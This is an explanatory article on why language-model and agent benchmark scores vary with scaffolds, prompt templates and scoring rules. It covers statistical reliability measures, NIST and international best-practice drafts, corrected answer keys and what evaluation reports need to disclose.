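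An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar gap in September, with best scores of 99.9% and 62.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the scaffolds differ. The standard one gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

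ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard scaffold but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapted one. Since the model could solve the games with the adapted scaffold, most of its failures under the standard one probably came from losing track of its earlier reasoning.

Both scores are valid, and ARC Prize now reports both. The standard scaffold measures how models compare when they all use the same interface, and the adapted one measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Comparing one company's adapted score with another's standard score would credit the first company for its scaffold as well as its model.

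### Are agent rankings about models?

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much agent rankings reflect the models themselves. Its main data are about 30,000 agent runs on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The same model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models.

They use a reliability coefficient, which is the fraction of the variance in the models' average results that comes from lasting differences between the models. For a benchmark with $n_T$ tasks and $n_S$ scaffolds, it is

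$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T\, n_S}}.$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. The term $\sigma_{MT}^2$ is large when different models are good at different tasks, and $\sigma_{MS}^2$ is large when different models do well with different scaffolds. Everything else, including chance, goes into $\sigma_e^2$. A scaffold that helps all models equally doesn't affect the coefficient, because it doesn't change their order.

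Adding tasks shrinks two of the three error terms but doesn't change $\sigma_{MS}^2/n_S$. Suppose $\sigma_M^2$ and $\sigma_{MS}^2$ are equal and the benchmark uses two scaffolds. Even with unlimited tasks, reliability can't exceed 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 0.67. With six scaffolds, the limit rises to 0.86.

Reliability on the nine benchmarks was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed pairs of a model and a scaffold, where how well the two match is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. For ranking the underlying models, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and unlimited extra tasks would add at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, they would raise it only from 0.148 to 0.153. Hardy and colleagues project a larger gain, from 0.44 to 0.75, from spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of using one.

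These benchmarks have only two or three scaffolds each, which gives very little data for estimating $\sigma_{MS}^2$. Hardy and colleagues also estimate how well two scaffolds agree on the order of the models, which on Online-Mind2Web is 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58. The contrast between ranking pairs and ranking models is more trustworthy than the exact number for any one benchmark.

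### How much difference does a scaffold make?

Two experiments from 2026 seem to disagree about how much of the variation comes from the test. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model under one scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5. Each of the three models came first under one of the scaffolds.

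The design favors this result because the models were chosen for being close together on a coding leaderboard, while the scaffolds ran from a deliberately minimal one, which didn't retry failed steps or check the model's work, to a full one that did both. The changes in first place are also weak evidence, since the leads were between 0.5 and 2.5 points and each score averages two runs. Chance alone produced gaps of that size in Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated runs.

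*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three scaffolds that programmers already use: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. It ran two models on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work. For a given model, pass rates differed between scaffolds by only 0 to 8 points, and most of the differences were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

With 50 tasks, however, the study could easily have missed a substantial effect. The 95% interval for the 8-point difference runs from 0 to 18 points. The two experiments are therefore compatible. Adding retries and checks to a bare scaffold can raise scores a lot, while switching between mature scaffolds may change them much less.

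Agents with similar pass rates can also work very differently. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although some of that gap may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. On tasks that required writing a program from scratch, OpenHands passed 69% and the other two passed 38%, but there were only eight such tasks. Hardy and colleagues likewise found that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score.

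A scaffold can also hide differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which an agent must collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result itself. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring rule checked the form of the submission and not its content, so a set of invented records scored as well as the correct set.

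Zhang, Motaali and their co-authors then left those decisions to the model and compared the submitted records with the true ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, eight models scored between 0.974, for Claude Fable 5, and 0, for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Correcting the scoring rule without changing the scaffold had left every model tied.

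## How can an evaluation be made to hold up?

### The same test for every model

The simplest way to keep templates and software from distorting a comparison is to give every model the same test. Stanford's HELM was an early attempt to do this on a large scale. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found that earlier work had tested the average model on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core tasks. Some prominent models had no task in common, so they could not be compared directly. The Stanford team ran 30 models from 12 organizations and raised the coverage to 96.0%.

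Liang and colleagues gave every model the same instructions and the same worked examples, normally five. They measured six qualities besides accuracy, including robustness. To measure robustness, they altered each question, for instance by adding typos, and counted the model's worst result across the versions. Models typically lost 5 to 10 points on question answering, but TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on questions about stories. Its accuracy on the unaltered questions was the third highest for that task, so a table of accuracy alone would not have shown this weakness.

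A shared procedure prevents developers from picking a template that favors their own model. But the shared template is still an arbitrary choice and may suit some models better than others, as Sclar and colleagues later found when they varied only the layout. In HELM, Anthropic's model scored 67.3% on a set of factual questions with one prompt format, but the same format lowered the open model BLOOM's score from about 60% to 8.5%.

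Liang and colleagues also compared three ways of running OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test. The first shows the model all the options together, as in an exam. The second puts each option in its own prompt and takes the most probable one. The third does the same but adjusts each probability for how likely the option is without the question.

| Presentation of the options | OPT (175B) | Anthropic-LM (52B) |
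|---|---|---|
| Separately, with the adjustment | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| Separately | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| All together | 30.9% | 69.6% |

The models are within 3 points of each other in the first two rows and almost 39 points apart in the third. If each model gets the method that suits it best, the gap is 11 points. Only this last comparison is not standardized. Liang and colleagues concluded that it is unclear in what sense using the same procedure for every model is fair.

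HELM was intended as a living benchmark, with new models and tasks added over time, and the package was still in use in 2026. But a standard procedure only makes results comparable among people who use the same standard, as Li, Fan and Zhuang's comparison of three packages showed.

### Testing with many prompts

An evaluator who can't find a neutral prompt can use many prompts and report how the scores vary. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, did this for 20 models and 39 tasks, collecting 6.5 million answers. For 25 of the tasks, they had GPT-3.5 write alternative instructions, then checked them by hand and kept about 200 per task. They then ran up to 16 open models on 100 questions with each instruction.

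One study used Kendall's W to measure how closely model rankings agreed across many prompts. W is 1 if every prompt ranks the models identically, and with that many prompts it almost equals the average Spearman rank correlation between two prompts. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple word tasks, such as writing a word without the letter "l", and from 0.63 to 0.87 on fifteen harder reasoning tasks. On one of the reasoning tasks, the model T0pp ranked first under one instruction and ninth under another.

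The reasoning prompts included an example of the expected answer format, which may have helped stabilize the rankings, although the tasks and models also differed. Mizrahi and colleagues scored the reasoning tasks by exact string matching, so some of the remaining instability may come from correct answers marked wrong because of their form, the problem Hua and colleagues described. The models were also small and dated from 2023 or earlier.

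*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3, on MMLU, GPQA-Diamond and a set of short factual questions. The models' score ranges often overlapped so much that an evaluator could have chosen a prompt to support a particular ranking.

Lior and colleagues also give a procedure for deciding how many prompts are enough. The evaluator first runs a cheap reference model under 100 variations of the prompt and treats its average score as the true value, then draws many random subsets of each size, starting with one prompt. The required number is the smallest subset size at which the average falls within 1 percentage point of the true value with at least 90% confidence. They apply the same test to the variance.

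A rough formula shows what drives the number. If a model's accuracy has a standard deviation of $s$ points across prompts, the average of $n$ random prompts falls within 1 point of the true average 90% of the time when

$$n \approx (1.645\, s)^2.$$

A standard deviation of 1 point requires 3 prompts, 2 points requires 11, and 5 points requires 68, so no single number works for every model and benchmark. The procedure can never return more than 100 prompts, because it draws its subsets from the same 100 prompts that define the true value. That is too few for an unstable model with a standard deviation of 8 points, which needs about 170 by the formula.

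Each additional prompt means another run of the benchmark. HELM's original runs cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of GPU time, so running them under ten prompts would have cost about $380,000 and used about 195,000 GPU hours. Evaluators can save money by asking fewer questions under each prompt, as Mizrahi and colleagues did. They can also use a small model to choose the number of prompts. Lior and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave a safe upper bound on the number needed for Llama 3.3 70B, though both models are from the same family.

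### Best, average or worst prompt?

Once there are several scores for each model, the evaluator has to decide how to summarize them. Suppose two models take a test under three prompts:

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Best | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| B | 72 | 71 | 70 | 72 | 71 | 70 |

A leads B by 8 points when only the first prompt is tested. A also leads on the best prompt, but B has a higher mean score and leads by 10 points on the worst prompt.

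A model's score on its best prompt matters most to a company that can tune a single prompt for its product. It also matters to someone assessing a dangerous ability, since a determined user will try many wordings. The mean score across prompts suits a public ranking, because people phrase their requests in many ways. The worst score matters where a failure would be serious and nobody controls the wording. The choice of score can change how models compare. Mizrahi and colleagues found that on simple word tasks, models built on LLaMA matched those built on Google's T5 under their best instructions but fell behind on average.

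In the example, B's 1-point lead on the mean is very weak evidence that B is better on average. A's score minus B's is 8, -1 and -10 points on the three prompts, so the standard error of the mean difference is about 5 points. Three prompts are enough to show that A's score depends heavily on the wording, but not to show which model has the higher average.

### What a margin of error covers

Many evaluators report a margin of error with a score. If a model answers a fraction $p$ of $N$ questions correctly, the usual standard error is

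$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For a score of 70% on 500 questions, the standard error is 2.05 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 4 points either way. This margin estimates how much the score would vary if the evaluator drew another 500 questions of the same kind. It doesn't cover the choice of prompt, because all 500 answers come from the same template. With a million questions the margin would shrink to 0.1 points, but switching templates could still move the score by 5. For the same reason, adding tasks doesn't remove an agent ranking's dependence on the scaffold.

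To include the prompt, the evaluator has to estimate its effect from several prompts. If the scores have a standard deviation of $s$ across prompts and the evaluator averages $k$ of them, the standard error becomes approximately

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{s^2}{k}}.$$

If $s$ is 3 points, the margin for a single prompt grows from 4 to 7 points. Averaging over ten prompts reduces it to 4.4 points.

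Even when the prompt is fixed, "accuracy" can mean two things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the given questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The usual margin of error is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, where the questions are fixed and only the randomness in the model's answers matters. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

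Keller and colleagues fitted generalized linear mixed models to results from 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and a multilingual version of MMLU. In its simplest form, a statistical model of this kind gives each language model $m$ an ability $a_m$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $d_i$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = a_m - d_i.$$

The analysis treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a population of questions. All 22 language models contribute to the difficulty estimates, so the intervals for generalized accuracy can be narrower than those from simple averages, provided the added assumptions are right.

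The method can also separate variance between questions from variance within them, as Romanou and colleagues did. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two tasks on which the models averaged about 83%. A model tended to get each question about small tables of data consistently right or consistently wrong, while its answers to the same question about logical fallacies varied more. An evaluator who runs more than one prompt template could also add a term for the template to such an analysis.

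### Official guidance in 2026

NIST has also drafted voluntary advice on running benchmarks, known as AI 800-2, which it announced on January 30, 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing a benchmark to fit the purpose, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. Comments closed on March 31, but NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December. In November it issued another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until February 22.

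NIST's AI 800-2 draft acknowledges that a statistical analysis may leave out the effect of prompt format. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University argue that NIST should ask evaluators to measure such effects. They recommend running each task several times, rewording the instructions, and reporting worst-case results as well as averages. They want repeated trials to be a basic requirement, while the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

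In more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agents often coped well with real technical faults, such as a service that timed out, but failed when the researchers reworded a request. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while a combined measure of consistency, robustness and awareness of likely failure improved only slightly. The researchers used a limited set of benchmarks and call these findings preliminary.

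The case for repeated runs is still strong. Suppose two agents each succeed 70% of the time. One always fails on the same 30% of tasks, so a company can avoid giving it those tasks. The other has a 30% chance of failing on any task, which leaves the company no way to avoid the failures by choosing tasks. A single run gives both agents about the same score. An evaluator who also wants to measure sensitivity to wording might need five runs under each of five wordings, which would cost 25 times as much as a single run.

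*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more specific advice on when to vary the prompt. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The document is the network's first of this kind, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026). The network advises evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way. How far to standardize the prompt depends on the purpose. An evaluator who wants to know the limits of a model's ability may tune the prompt for that model, because a prompt that works badly for it reveals little about what it can do.

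Tuning brings back the risk of reporting a lucky maximum. To avoid this, the network recommends dividing the questions into three sets. The evaluator explores with a handful, tunes on 70% to 80%, and uses the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. The final score is then less precise because it is based on fewer questions. With a benchmark of 500 questions, only 100 to 150 remain for the final score, and the margin of error at 70% accuracy grows from 4 points to between 7 and 9. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb. An evaluator with a small benchmark would do better to tune on questions from outside it.

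### Repairing the benchmarks themselves

Better procedures can't fix everything, because models may have been prepared very differently for the test. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, regards them as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). His *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) finds that benchmarks are scientifically useful mainly for ranking models, not for evaluating any single one. On this view, a score of 70% means little on its own, but which of two models scores higher on the same test can still be informative.

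With language models, even the ranking is doubtful, because they train on huge amounts of internet text and evaluators don't know what that text contained. Hardt warns in his book that rankings can be distorted when some models have seen more test-like material than others. This probably contributes to brittleness too. Mizrahi and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did better on instructions they had seen in training than on paraphrases of them, so a template can favor a model that saw it in training.

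If unequal preparation is the problem, one fix would be to give every model the same practice on the task before testing it. This requires further training, which outsiders can do with open models but often not with closed ones. Secret questions are easier to arrange. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a voluntary NIST program, launched in summer 2026, that tests submitted models on data they have not seen. NIST cautioned against reading too much into the early results because the first version has few datasets. Secret questions prevent models from memorizing the answers, but they don't equalize practice on similar tasks.

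Some benchmarks need a more basic repair because their answer keys are wrong. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of the validity of language model benchmarks, recommends error analysis. In one such analysis, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists reviewed questions, reference solutions and model answers from six physics benchmarks. Most of the supposed errors they examined came from faulty grading, wrong reference solutions or ambiguous questions.

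After the physicists corrected or removed the flawed items, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. On another benchmark it rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The corrected scores cover only the remaining questions, so part of the rise may come from a change in the mix of questions. Varying the prompts would not have exposed these faults, because a wrong answer key is wrong under every prompt.

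### What another team needs to reproduce a score

A team that wants to reproduce a score has to rebuild the template, the model's settings and the scoring rule. The international network's list of what evaluators should record covers most of this. Together with the sources of variation described so far, it implies that a report should disclose:

- the exact model version, the provider that ran it, and any known details of how the provider served it
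- the benchmark version and the questions used, including any that the evaluator excluded
- the full prompt template, with the system message and the worked examples in order
- the temperature, reasoning effort, output limit and number of trials
- the extraction rule, or the LLM judge with its version and prompt, and the method of combining trials
- the evaluation package and the exact version of its code, plus the scaffold for an agent
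- the logs of what each model received and wrote, and of what any judge decided

If the evaluator tuned the prompt, the report should also describe the discarded versions. Logs of the model's answers are especially useful because another team can rescore them without paying to run the model again. "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) released all its prompts and outputs in 2022.

Mizrahi and colleagues noted in 2024 that the reports on LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini did not give the instruction templates behind their scores. They accept that developers may have reasons to withhold templates, such as keeping test material out of training data. But a developer can publish a template without the questions that go into it, so this reason justifies little of the secrecy.

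The evidence on current practice is less direct. When NIST announced its draft in January 2026, it described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". According to Princeton University's comment, the draft classes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. In 2026, Zhang, Xu and colleagues were still calling on developers to disclose their scaffolds.

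Another team can sometimes get a similar score without a full description of how the evaluation was run, as Epoch AI found with GPQA. Guessing the missing details is much less likely to work for agent tests, because the team also has to match the scaffold.
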